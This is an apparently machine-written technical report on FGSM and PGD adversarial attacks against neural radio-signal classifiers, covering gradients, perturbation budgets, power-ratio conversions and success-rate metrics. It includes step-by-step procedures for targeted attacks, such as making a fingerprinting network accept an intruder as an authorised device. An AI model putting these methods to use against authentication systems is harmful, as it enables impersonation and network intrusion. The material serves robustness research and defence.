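# FGSM and PGD attacks on neural signal classifiers, non-targeted and targeted

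## Neural signal classifiers and the perturbations that fool them

A neural signal classifier is a neural network that labels a short stretch of received radio signal with, for example, its modulation scheme or the identity of the transmitting device. An adversarial perturbation is a small signal, computed for the network, that changes the label when an attacker adds it to the input. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) name the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many, as the most popular methods for an attacker who knows the network. Either method can be used for a non-targeted attack, which succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label, or a targeted attack, which succeeds only if it outputs the one the attacker chose.

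### From antenna to label

A transmitter sends information by varying the amplitude, phase or frequency of a carrier wave, and the modulation scheme is the rule for that variation. BPSK switches the carrier between two phases to convey one bit at a time. QPSK uses four phases to convey two bits at a time, and QAM16 uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase to convey four.

The receiver multiplies the incoming signal by a cosine at the carrier frequency and, separately, by a sine, then filters out the high frequencies and samples both results at regular intervals (Ijaz and Aafaq, 2026, *HFEMCNet*). The cosine branch gives the in-phase value I[n], and the sine branch gives the quadrature value Q[n]. Engineers write each pair, called an I/Q sample, as one complex number, I[n] + jQ[n], whose length is the carrier's amplitude at that moment and whose angle is its phase. A clean QPSK signal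 puts its symbols at four points on the I/Q plane. Noise spreads those points into clouds, and a mismatch between the transmitter's and receiver's clocks rotates them.

Earlier classifiers used statistics that experts had designed by hand. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, instead fed the samples straight into a convolutional network, as an array with two rows (I and Q) and one column per time step. A convolutional layer slides short filters along the array. O'Shea et al. reasoned that training would shape these filters into something like matched filters, which conventional receivers use to pick known symbol shapes out of noise.

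The last layer outputs one raw score, or logit, z for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. Suppose a three-class network outputs logits of 2.0 for QPSK, 1.5 for QAM16 and −1.0 for BPSK. The probabilities are then about 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, and the label is QPSK. Lowering the QPSK logit and raising the QAM16 logit by 0.3 each changes the label to QAM16. An attacker can therefore change the label by changing which logit is highest, without overwhelming the signal with noise.

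The loss measures the network's error during training. It is usually cross-entropy, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the true class, y. This loss is zero when p_y is one and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, θ, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. This gradient has one entry for every number in the input, so an example of 128 complex samples yields 256 entries. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding I or Q value rises. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) describes the non-targeted attack as the inverse of training, since it uses the same loss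 but changes the input to increase it.

### Two tasks and the reasons to attack them

Modulation classification comes early in processing an unfamiliar signal, because a receiver must know the modulation scheme before it can recover the bits. *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists demodulation, locating interference sources and spectrum management among the uses of modulation classification. It also supports dynamic spectrum access, in which radios share a band by sensing who else is using it.

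The attacker is often the transmitter itself. Flowers and colleagues model an eavesdropper who isolates a signal, classifies its modulation and may then demodulate it. Any wrong label gives the transmitter some protection, so a non-targeted attack is enough. That protection is of little use if the perturbation also ruins the message for its intended recipient, so they treat the bit error rate at the friendly receiver as the main measure of this harm. Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, review work in which one receiver's classifier fails while another receiver still decodes the signal with little loss. A targeted attack, which aims for a specific wrong label, has other uses. Flowers and colleagues mention primary user emulation, in which an attacker passes for the user with first claim on a band and so disrupts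 the sharing arrangement.

RF fingerprinting identifies the device that sent a signal, whatever the signal contains. Mixers, oscillators and amplifiers all deviate slightly from their specifications, which leaves traces in the waveform that do not disturb communication. In *The RFML Ecosystem*, Wong, Clark and colleagues (2020) note that these traces differ even between transmitters of the same brand and model, and that cheap Internet-of-Things devices are easier to fingerprint than military ones. The same flaws are a nuisance in modulation classification, where the label should not depend on the device.

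Ma and colleagues treat fingerprinting as a lightweight way to authenticate devices. Their test system has one software-defined receiver and ten commercial transmitters that use LoRa, a low-power radio protocol. If a network admits devices by their fingerprints, an intruder would want to be classified as one particular authorised device, so the targeted attack is the natural threat. A non-targeted attack could still lock out a legitimate device.

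### RML2016.10a and VT-CNN2

Much of the evidence on modulation classifiers comes from one public dataset, RML2016.10a. O'Shea and West (2016), in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, simulated it with an open-source software-radio toolkit. They used the works of Shakespeare as the content of the digital signals and a podcast episode for the analog ones. They then passed the signals through a simulated channel that added clock drift, fading, echoes and noise, and cut the result into windows of 128 complex samples.

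The dataset covers eight digital schemes (BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, QAM16, QAM64, CPFSK, GFSK and PAM4) and three analog ones (WBFM, AM-SSB and AM-DSB). The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the signal relative to that of the noise, runs from −20 to 18 decibels (dB) in steps of 2 dB. There are 1,000 examples of each scheme at each of the 20 SNRs, or 220,000 in total. The survey *Deep Learning Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2022) found that most research in the area used this dataset, and Ijaz and Aafaq still chose it as one of their three benchmarks in 2026.

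Their comparison of 14 networks on RML2016.10a shows how hard the task is with no attacker present. At −20 dB every network was right 9 to 10% of the time, about what guessing among 11 classes would achieve. At 18 dB accuracies ranged from 76% to 93%. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable. On an earlier version of the dataset, O'Shea and colleagues found that networks confused 8PSK with QPSK, because 8PSK's eight phases include QPSK's four. The networks also confused WBFM with AM-DSB, because both shrink to a bare carrier whenever the speaker pauses.

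Accuracy under attack means little without the accuracy on clean signals at the same SNR, because at very low SNR the clean accuracy is already so low that an attack can hardly reduce it.

VT-CNN2, the network that accompanies the dataset, is small. It follows the larger of the two convolutional designs in the paper by O'Shea and colleagues. The first layer has 256 filters that process I and Q separately, three time steps at a time, and the second has 80 filters that combine the two. A fully connected layer of 256 neurons and an 11-way softmax output follow. O'Shea and West state that they had optimised the network for the preceding dataset and had not tuned it for RML2016.10a. The overall accuracy of about 87.4% in the original paper was also measured on that earlier dataset, which its publisher, DeepSig, lists as RadioML 2016.04C. Because VT-CNN2 is a modest network from 2016, attack results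 on it may not carry over unchanged to stronger networks.

### Adversarial perturbations and their size

The idea of adversarial perturbations came from image recognition. Szegedy and colleagues described them in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), using an optimisation routine called L-BFGS, and the survey *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026) dates the field from that attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The standard example is a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a faint computed pattern is added. Adesina and colleagues give the radio equivalent, a QPSK signal that a classifier labels 16-QAM.

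An early study on radio was that of Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, who attacked VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a. They define the adversarial perturbation of an input x as the smallest v that changes the label:

minimise ‖v‖₂ subject to label(x + v) ≠ label(x)

Here ‖v‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of v. They consider this norm the natural one for wireless work because it accounts for the power of the perturbation. An exact solution is hard to compute, so practical methods approximate it. FGSM and PGD fix a perturbation budget, ε, and search for a damaging v within it.

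Radio engineers compare powers in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of a ratio. Sadeghi and Larsson proposed two such measures for attacks. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) compares the power of the perturbation, P_v, with that of the signal, P_x:

PSR = 10 log₁₀(P_v / P_x)

The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) compares it with the power of the noise. In decibels the two differ by the SNR:

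PNR = PSR + SNR

Power grows with the square of amplitude, so the amplitude ratio is 10^(PSR/20). At a PSR of −20 dB the perturbation has one hundredth of the signal's power and one tenth of its amplitude.

| PSR | Power relative to signal | Amplitude relative to signal | PNR when SNR is 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 1/10 | 0.32 | 0 dB |
| −20 dB | 1/100 | 0.10 | −10 dB |
| −30 dB | 1/1,000 | 0.03 | −20 dB |

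Sadeghi and Larsson count a perturbation as more or less imperceptible when its PNR is 0 dB or lower, meaning that it is no stronger than the noise already present. At all three noise levels they plotted, an attacker with full knowledge of VT-CNN2 could use perturbations about as strong as the noise to make it misclassify every signal. In a separate test, jamming with random noise did far less damage than a single computed perturbation of equal power reused across many signals.

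Not every study reports PSR. Flowers and colleagues use the inverse ratio, Es/Ej, in which 10 dB corresponds to a PSR of −10 dB. Others report ε, a limit on the change to each I or Q value, which depends on how the researchers scaled their data. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, use values of ε from 0.05 to 0.2 on their own normalised signals and call the largest barely perceptible. O'Shea and West describe scaling each RML2016.10a example to unit energy. Each example has 256 numbers, so a typical I or Q value is about 0.06, and a change of 0.2 would be about three times as large as the value itself. Values of ε from different datasets are therefore not comparable unless they are converted to power ratios.

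### What the attacker knows and where the perturbation enters

An attacker with white-box access has the network's weights, which are needed to compute an input gradient. A black-box attacker lacks them and must usually train a substitute network, compute the perturbation on that, and hope that it also fools the original network.

Papers differ in how they use "black-box". Ma and colleagues call an attack black-box when the attacker knows neither the network nor its training data, and grey-box when the attacker knows only one of them. Sadeghi and Larsson called their attack through a substitute network black-box, but Flowers and colleagues point out that it assumed knowledge of the whole training dataset, which would make it grey-box under Ma and colleagues' definition. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic defend the white-box assumption, arguing that a growing number of platforms offer open-source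 models.

A separate matter is how the perturbation gets to the classifier. Flowers and colleagues distinguish three routes:

- **Direct access:** the attacker adds the perturbation to the classifier's input, inside the receiver's processing chain.
- **Self-protect:** the transmitter adds it to its own signal before sending.
- **Cover:** a separate device transmits it, and the two signals combine only at the receiver.

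When an attacker sends a perturbation over the air, the channel and the receiver's processing can weaken or distort it before it reaches the network. An attacker with direct access to the network's input avoids these effects and controls every number that enters the network.

Most published comparisons of FGSM and PGD on radio signals use direct access, including some that describe a transmitted attack. Sadeghi and Larsson describe an attacker who transmits, but they applied no channel to the perturbation, so Flowers and colleagues class the attack as direct access. Ma and colleagues add their perturbations after the receiver has synchronised and normalised the signal, which they say represents the worst case. Success rates obtained with direct access measure how fragile the classifier is, not what a remote transmitter could achieve.

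Direct access can still be a realistic threat when signal data is sent elsewhere or stored before classification. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic give the example of Open-RAN, an approach to building mobile networks from several vendors' components. I/Q data may pass between those components or be stored at the network's edge, and an attacker who gains access to it can alter the samples without transmitting anything.

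## Any wrong label or one chosen label: the two objectives

An attacker who will accept any wrong label tries to make the loss on the true label, y, as large as possible. An attacker who wants one particular label, t, tries to make the loss on that label as small as possible. The budget is the same in both cases:

non-targeted: maximise L(x + v, y) over v, subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ε

targeted: minimise L(x + v, t) over v, subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ε

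Here L(x, c) = −log p_c is the cross-entropy loss for any label c. The norm may be ‖v‖₂ or ‖v‖∞. The second is the largest absolute value among the entries of v, so bounding it limits the change to each I or Q value. Sadeghi and Larsson give the example of an attacker who wants the network to label a QPSK signal as AM-DSB.

An attack's success depends on the predicted label, which the loss tracks only loosely. The classifier must predict the true label y if it gives y a probability p_y above one half, and it cannot predict y if p_y is below 1/C, where C is the number of classes. With 11 modulation schemes, a non-targeted attack has therefore certainly failed if the loss on the true label is below 0.69 and certainly succeeded if it is above 2.40. Between those values, the outcome depends on how the other classes share the remaining probability. A targeted attack is certain to have succeeded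 if the loss on the target label is below 0.69, and it cannot have succeeded if that loss is above 2.40.

### The gradient behind each step

Substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives

L(x, c) = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − z_c

The derivative of this with respect to a logit z_k is p_k for every class except c, and p_c − 1 for c itself. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, note that this result follows from softmax and cross-entropy alone, whatever the architecture of the network. Each logit also has its own gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓz_k, and the chain rule combines the two:

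∇ₓL(x, c) = Σ_k p_k ∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_c

A non-targeted attacker sets c = y and moves up this gradient. Since the probabilities add up to one, the same expression can take another form:

∇ₓL(x, y) = Σ_{k≠y} p_k (∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_y)

Each bracket is a direction that raises the logit of one wrong class relative to the true class, and its weight is the probability of that wrong class. The step therefore pushes mainly toward the most likely wrong classes. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.60 for QPSK, 0.37 for QAM16 and 0.03 for BPSK, the QAM16 direction has about 12 times the weight of the BPSK direction.

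Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, rank the classes from the highest logit down and regroup the sum by neighbouring ranks:

(1 − p₁)(∇ₓz₂ − ∇ₓz₁) + (1 − p₁ − p₂)(∇ₓz₃ − ∇ₓz₂) + …

In the same example, the coefficients are 0.40 and 0.03. Yu and colleagues focus on the leading term because a non-targeted attacker has to close the gap between the top two logits.

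A targeted attacker sets c = t and moves down the gradient, in the direction

−∇ₓL(x, t) = Σ_{k≠t} p_k (∇ₓz_t − ∇ₓz_k)

If the network is confident, p_y is close to one, only one term matters, and the direction is nearly ∇ₓz_t − ∇ₓz_y, which points from the true class toward the target. If the network is less sure, the terms for other classes also matter. With BPSK as the target in the example, the direction "BPSK over QPSK" has a weight of 0.60 and "BPSK over QAM16" has 0.37, so the attack uses a good part of its perturbation budget to lower QAM16's score relative to BPSK's.

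With only two classes, the non-targeted direction is p_t(∇ₓz_t − ∇ₓz_y) and the targeted direction is p_y(∇ₓz_t − ∇ₓz_y). These vectors differ in length, but their corresponding entries have the same sign, so in exact arithmetic a method that uses only the sign takes the same step for either goal.

### One boundary or all of them

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the region of inputs to which a linear classifier assigns label y as a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. Each face is the boundary with one other class. The clean signal lies inside, and a non-targeted attack succeeds when it moves the signal out through any face.

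A targeted attack has to move the signal into the target class's region, where z_t is higher than every other logit. This requires C − 1 conditions to hold at once, or ten for RML2016.10a. If the target's region doesn't border the region where the signal starts, the signal must pass through a third class's region to reach it.

Every successful targeted attack is also a successful non-targeted attack, so the smallest perturbation that produces some wrong label is never larger than the smallest one that produces a chosen wrong label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) treat a non-targeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for attacking every possible target and keeping the smallest perturbation. Sadeghi and Larsson's algorithm searches over the targets in this way.

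*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) gives a different reason for the advantage of non-targeted attacks: with 11 modulation types, a targeted attack has only 10 possible directions, while a non-targeted attack has no such restriction. This explanation is not quite right for a single gradient step, which has one direction whatever the goal. The non-targeted attacker has more freedom because the step may end at any wrong label.

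The distance to a boundary is easy to calculate if the logits are linear near x. A perturbation v changes the difference z_k − z_y by the dot product of v and ∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_y. If no entry of v may exceed ε, the largest possible change is ε times the L1 norm of that gradient difference (the sum of the absolute values of its entries), and the attacker achieves it by giving every entry of v the size ε and the matching sign. The smallest ε that brings class k level with the true class is therefore

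ε_k = (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_y‖₁

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this ratio to find the nearest boundary. For a limit on ‖v‖₂, the L2 norm replaces the L1 norm.

Suppose a network's logits for a BPSK signal are 5 for BPSK, 4 for QPSK and 1 for AM-DSB. Suppose also that the L1 norm of the gradient difference from BPSK is 200 for QPSK and 250 for AM-DSB.

| Class | Logit gap to BPSK | L1 norm | ε that closes the gap |
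|---|---|---|---|
| QPSK | 1 | 200 | 0.005 |
| AM-DSB | 4 | 250 | 0.016 |

A non-targeted attack succeeds with ε just above 0.005. An attack that targets AM-DSB needs an ε of at least 0.016, which is 3.2 times the amplitude and about 10 dB more power. If the signal has unit energy spread over 256 numbers, as in RML2016.10a, the two perturbations have PSRs of about −22 dB and −12 dB.

The figure for AM-DSB is a minimum because QPSK can still end up with the highest logit. At ε = 0.016, a perturbation aimed at QPSK could raise its logit by 3.2 relative to BPSK. If the perturbation aimed at AM-DSB produces even a third of that rise, QPSK overtakes both BPSK and AM-DSB, and the label is wrong but not the one the attacker chose. The linear estimate is also less reliable for the target label, because a real network's logits are nonlinear and the estimate has to hold over a longer distance.

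The most likely wrong class may not have the nearest boundary. Suppose the L1 norm for AM-DSB were 1,000 instead of 250. Its boundary would then be at ε = 0.004, closer than the QPSK boundary. But QPSK has a probability of 0.27 and AM-DSB only 0.01, so even with the steeper gradient for AM-DSB, the QPSK term in the non-targeted gradient would be about four times as large. The step would therefore move mostly toward the QPSK boundary, even though it is farther away. Checking each target separately avoids this mistake.

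### Logit differences

Researchers can follow a signal's progress toward a boundary by watching its logits as the perturbation grows. Flowers and colleagues define a difference in logits for the source class s, the signal's true class:

Δ_source = z_s − max_{k≠s} z_k

A positive value means that the label is correct, and a negative value means that a non-targeted attack has succeeded. The size shows how far the signal is from changing label, which a plain accuracy figure does not. Bao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on DL-Based IoT Device Identification*, use the same quantity and add one for the target:

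Δ_target = z_t − max_{k≠t} z_k

Δ_target becomes positive only when the targeted attack succeeds. In the invented example, the clean signal has Δ_source = 1 and, with AM-DSB as the target, Δ_target = −4. If a perturbation changes the logits to 3 for BPSK, 4.5 for QPSK and 4 for AM-DSB, then Δ_source is −1.5 and Δ_target is −0.5. The classifier now labels the signal QPSK, which is wrong but is not the target label.

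Bao and colleagues observed this intermediate state in real signals. They trained a network to tell apart eight power amplifiers of the same model, connected to the receiver by cable, and attacked it with the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps. When they aimed signals from amplifier PA2 at the label PA3, the PA2 and PA3 logits crossed at a perturbation level of 0.0018, and the predicted label changed directly from PA2 to PA3. When they aimed at PA4, the label was wrong at 0.0002 but did not become PA4 until 0.0018. Reaching the chosen label therefore took nine times the amplitude needed for any wrong label, or about 19 dB more power. This result is for a single pair of devices, and there was no such gap when the target was PA3.

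The intermediate labels are not random. Flowers and colleagues followed one BPSK signal and one QAM16 signal under a non-targeted FGSM attack of increasing strength. The BPSK signal changed label at a PSR of about −15 dB, but the network still classified it as another linear modulation, one whose symbols are points on the I/Q plane. The QAM16 signal changed label at only about −30 dB. At the highest strengths the network labelled it QAM64, but only narrowly, so strengthening the perturbation had moved the signal back toward its true label. Flowers and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a targeted attack depends heavily on the pair of modulations. One signal per scheme is weak evidence, but the conclusion fits the gradient formula, in which likely confusions have the most weight.

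Logit differences are useful for comparing signals on one network but not for comparing networks, because multiplying every logit by ten makes every difference ten times as large without changing any label.

### When the gradient rounds to zero

The scale of the logits can also affect whether an attack works. As p_y approaches one, every weight p_k in the non-targeted gradient approaches zero. FGSM can still take a step when the gradient is small, because it uses only the sign of each entry, but a gradient of exactly zero gives no step.

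In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to one when the true logit exceeds the next-largest logit by more than about 17. The factor p_y − 1 is then exactly zero, and the gradient loses the part that lowers the true logit. The part that raises the wrong logits becomes zero only when the gap reaches about 100, because exp(−100) is close to the smallest positive number that the format can hold.

The targeted gradient, by contrast, approaches its full size as the network becomes more confident in the true label. This is because p_t approaches zero, so the gradient's factor for the target logit, p_t − 1, approaches −1, while its factor for the true logit approaches +1. After a successful attack, the targeted gradient fades as p_t approaches one, while the non-targeted gradient grows as p_y falls. Yu and colleagues analyse rounding errors separately for each goal, before and after success.

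Katzir and Elovici demonstrated the effect with defensive distillation, a training method that enlarges a network's logits, in this case by a factor of roughly 15. They trained the network to distinguish two handwritten digits, a task for which the non-targeted and targeted steps have the same sign in exact arithmetic. After distillation, non-targeted FGSM failed on most images, while targeted FGSM still changed the labels. Rounding is the natural explanation for the difference.

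A targeted attack can still stall if the software computes the loss from probabilities that have rounded to zero. Carlini and Wagner found that an older targeted attack, L-BFGS, made no progress on distilled networks because the softmax outputs and their gradients had rounded to zero. These results are compatible if the programs computed the loss differently. Software that computes p_t before taking its logarithm loses the gradient information once p_t rounds to zero, but software that works directly from the logits can avoid this by using the simplified factor p_t − 1. Carlini and Wagner point out that dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax also fixes the problem.

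Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested that remedy on an image classifier that had seemed robust. They ran 100 iterations of non-targeted PGD on 1,000 images, with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling restored the gradient and gave a much lower estimate of robustness, although it cannot change the label the network assigns to any image.

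Another remedy is to replace cross-entropy with a loss built on logit differences. A non-targeted attacker can maximise −Δ_source, and a targeted attacker can maximise Δ_target, neither of which involves exponentials. Carlini and Wagner base their attacks on the targeted form.

These experiments used images, but the derivation holds for any network with a softmax output and cross-entropy loss, including a signal classifier. If a non-targeted attack fails on a very confident signal classifier, the researcher should scale down the logits and repeat the attack before calling the classifier robust.

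### Counting successes

Ma and colleagues define the success rate over all M test signals:

non-targeted success rate = (number of signals with label(x + v) ≠ y) / M

targeted success rate = (number of signals with label(x + v) = t) / M

Both rates are above zero even without an attack. The non-targeted rate is one minus the accuracy, so it includes every signal the network would have misclassified anyway. On RML2016.10a, the non-targeted rate without an attack is 7% to 24% at an SNR of 18 dB, depending on the network, and about 90% at −20 dB.

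The targeted rate includes the target class's own signals, which need no perturbation to receive the label t. If the C classes are equally common and the network is accurate, an attacker who does nothing scores about 1/C. In Ma and colleagues' system of ten LoRa devices this floor is 10%. The rate for signals from the other classes, r, follows from the reported rate, R, if the target's own signals all keep their label:

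r = (R − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C)

At a PSR of −30 dB, Ma and colleagues' PGD attack on a convolutional network had a targeted success rate of 21.3%. On this assumption, it made the network assign the target label to only about 12.6% of the other devices' packets. The difference between the two figures shrinks as the success rate rises, and is negligible at 98.9%.

Guessing gives another baseline. A network that picks labels at random produces some wrong label far more often than a chosen one:

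| Number of labels | Any wrong label | One chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 11 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 24 | 95.8% | 4.2% |

A non-targeted success rate of 90% on ten devices could therefore mean either that the attack has reduced the network to guessing or that the network now gives every signal the same label. Ma and colleagues found the latter with universal perturbations, where they applied the same perturbation to every packet. At high power, the success rate levelled off at 90% because the network attributed all packets to one device, which was correct for a tenth of them. The same perturbation would score 100% as a targeted attack on that label. Bao and colleagues saw accuracy under non-targeted attack settle at 12.5% for their eight amplifiers and took it as a sign of random labels, but a single repeated label would give the same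 figure. Distinguishing these cases requires the full table of true and predicted labels.

Studies differ in which signals they count when measuring attack success. For one of their image datasets, Carlini and Wagner used only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack, so errors it already made could not count as successes. Excluding signals that truly belong to the target class removes the 1/C floor on the targeted success rate.

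The success rate of a targeted attack also depends on the target. Carlini and Wagner report results for targeted FGSM, with no limit on the size of the perturbation, on a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attack succeeded for 99% of images with the easiest target for each image, 51% with a random target (their average case) and 1% with the hardest. A single targeted success rate therefore means little without a description of how the targets were chosen.

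Reporting each source class separately shows differences that an average hides. When Bao and colleagues raised the perturbation level from 0.001 to 0.002, the targeted success rate for amplifier PA1 rose from 20.0% to 67.5%, while a stronger perturbation made little difference for PA7. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports every pair of classes in a dataset of 24 modulation schemes. Its measure, A(s, t), is the share of signals from class s that the network labels t after the attack. Under PGD, BPSK was among the easiest classes to move signals out of, and 16PSK was among the easiest to move them into. The study sets A(s, t) to zero where source and target are the same, so signals already in the target class don't count as successes. An average of the table should leave out those 24 cells, because with them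 included even a perfect attack would score only 95.8%.

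## The fast gradient sign method on a signal

FGSM changes every I and Q value of a signal by the same amount, ε, up or down, whichever raises the classifier's loss. The non-targeted attack fits on one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x′ is the attacked signal, L is the cross-entropy loss and y is the true label.

### One step, value by value

For an example of 128 complex samples, the attacker proceeds as follows:

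1. Run the 256 numbers of x forward through the network to get the logits and probabilities.
2. Compute the loss on the true label, −log p_y.
3. Work backward through the network (backpropagation) to get the gradient, with one entry for each I or Q value.
4. Replace each entry with its sign: +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative, 0 if it is exactly zero.
5. Multiply the signs by ε.
6. Add the result to x.

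FGSM does not check whether the label has changed, so the attacker has to run x′ through the network to find out. The method is attractive because computing x′ takes only one forward and one backward pass, but Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) note in *SafeAMC* that it finds a weaker perturbation than an iterative attack does.

For a targeted attack, the chosen label t replaces y and a minus replaces the plus:

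x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

Ma and colleagues use both formulas against their fingerprinting networks. Switching from the non-targeted attack to the targeted one requires replacing the correct label y with the target t and changing the plus sign to a minus. Changing only the label moves the signal away from the target, and changing only the sign raises the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

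Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic write the step separately for the I row and the Q row. The result is the same, because the sign of each gradient entry does not depend on the others. On the I/Q plane, each complex sample moves diagonally by √2 · ε, in one of four directions, so in general both its amplitude and its phase change. *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space* (2025) adds a variant that preserves phase. It takes the ordinary step, then combines each sample's new amplitude with its original phase.

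### Why the sign, and when the gradient itself is better

The sign looks wasteful, since it discards the information about which values matter most. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justify it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by treating the loss as linear near x. If g is the gradient, then

L(x + v, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σ_i g_i v_i

If no entry of v may exceed ε in size, each term g_i v_i of the sum is at most ε|g_i|. Setting v_i = ε sign(g_i), as for the logit differences earlier, brings every term to its limit, and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, no other v within the limit raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

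A limit on total power leads to a different answer. If ‖v‖₂ may not exceed ρ, a large change to one value uses up power that the attacker could have spent on others. The best plan is to change each value in proportion to its gradient entry:

v = ρ · g / ‖g‖₂

This is the fast gradient method (FGM), and its predicted rise is ρ‖g‖₂. The targeted version uses the gradient of the loss on t and a minus sign, as before. An invented gradient for two complex samples shows the difference, with ε = 0.01 and equal power for both methods:

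| | I₁ | Q₁ | I₂ | Q₂ | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | |
| FGSM | +0.010 | −0.010 | +0.010 | −0.010 | 0.0120 |
| FGM | +0.017 | −0.003 | +0.006 | −0.008 | 0.0141 |

FGSM changes Q₁ by as much as I₁, even though Q₁ hardly affects the loss. At equal power, the rise in loss predicted for FGSM is ‖g‖₁ / (√n ‖g‖₂) times the rise predicted for FGM, where n is the number of values. This factor is one only if all the entries of g have the same size. If the entries follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the factor is about 0.8, and FGSM needs about 2 dB more power for the same predicted effect. If a quarter of the entries are equal in size and the rest are zero, FGSM needs 6 dB more.

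A limit on each value suits images, where a small enough change to every pixel is invisible. A transmitter is limited in power instead, which favours FGM, and Sadeghi and Larsson build their attack on FGM. FGM also has no preferred axes, so if a phase offset rotates the I/Q plane and the gradient with it, the FGM perturbation rotates too. The FGSM perturbation generally does not rotate with them, because its four diagonal directions stay fixed.

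Papers use the names FGSM and FGM inconsistently. *Frequency-based Automated Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversaries* (2020) calls a single step with a limit on ‖v‖₂ FGSM, while this report calls it FGM. A reader has to check the norm before comparing results.

### Converting ε to a power ratio

FGSM adds ε or −ε to both the I and the Q value of each complex sample, so every sample of the perturbation has power ε² + ε² = 2ε². (Entries with a gradient of exactly zero would lower this slightly.) If the signal's average power per complex sample is P_x, then

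PSR = 10 log₁₀(2ε² / P_x)

and, in the other direction,

ε = √(P_x · 10^(PSR/10) / 2)

Flowers and colleagues assume an average energy of 1 per transmitted symbol and use 8 samples per symbol, so P_x is 1/8. At a PSR of −10 dB, the formula gives ε = √(0.1/16) ≈ 0.079.

That number applies only to their scaling. Their network rescales each input to an average power of 1 before classifying it, and the same attack has an ε of about 0.22 when measured on the rescaled input. With the unit-energy scaling that O'Shea and West describe for RML2016.10a, P_x is 1/128 and the attack's ε is about 0.02.

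| Scaling of the signal | P_x | ε at a PSR of −10 dB | PSR at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit energy per 128-sample example | 1/128 | 0.020 | −1.9 dB |
| Unit energy per symbol of 8 samples | 1/8 | 0.079 | −14.0 dB |
| Average power of 1 | 1 | 0.224 | −23.0 dB |

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic call an ε of 0.05 insignificant on their normalised data. That is fair if their normalisation gives an average power of 1, but on unit-energy examples the same ε would produce a perturbation with almost two thirds of the signal's power.

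Published descriptions of the scaling can be unreliable. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) attacks VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a and defines ε as a limit on ‖v‖₂, with values between 0.005 and 0.03. On unit-energy examples, those limits would mean PSRs between −46 and −30 dB. But the paper reports an average signal-to-perturbation ratio of 15.6 dB (a PSR of −15.6 dB), measured after a filter that changes the ratio by only about half a decibel on average. A limit of 0.01 on each entry of v would fit that figure much better, though a different scaling of the data could also explain the mismatch. The safest course is to measure the average power of the data as loaded and report the PSR. Maroto and colleagues likewise recommend limiting perturbations relative to the signal's energy.

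The stored examples already contain noise, which complicates the conversion at low SNR. If P_x includes the noise, then at an SNR of 0 dB only half of P_x is signal power, and the PSR relative to the signal alone is 3 dB higher than the formula gives. At an SNR of 10 dB, it is only 0.4 dB higher.

### What one step does to a modulation classifier

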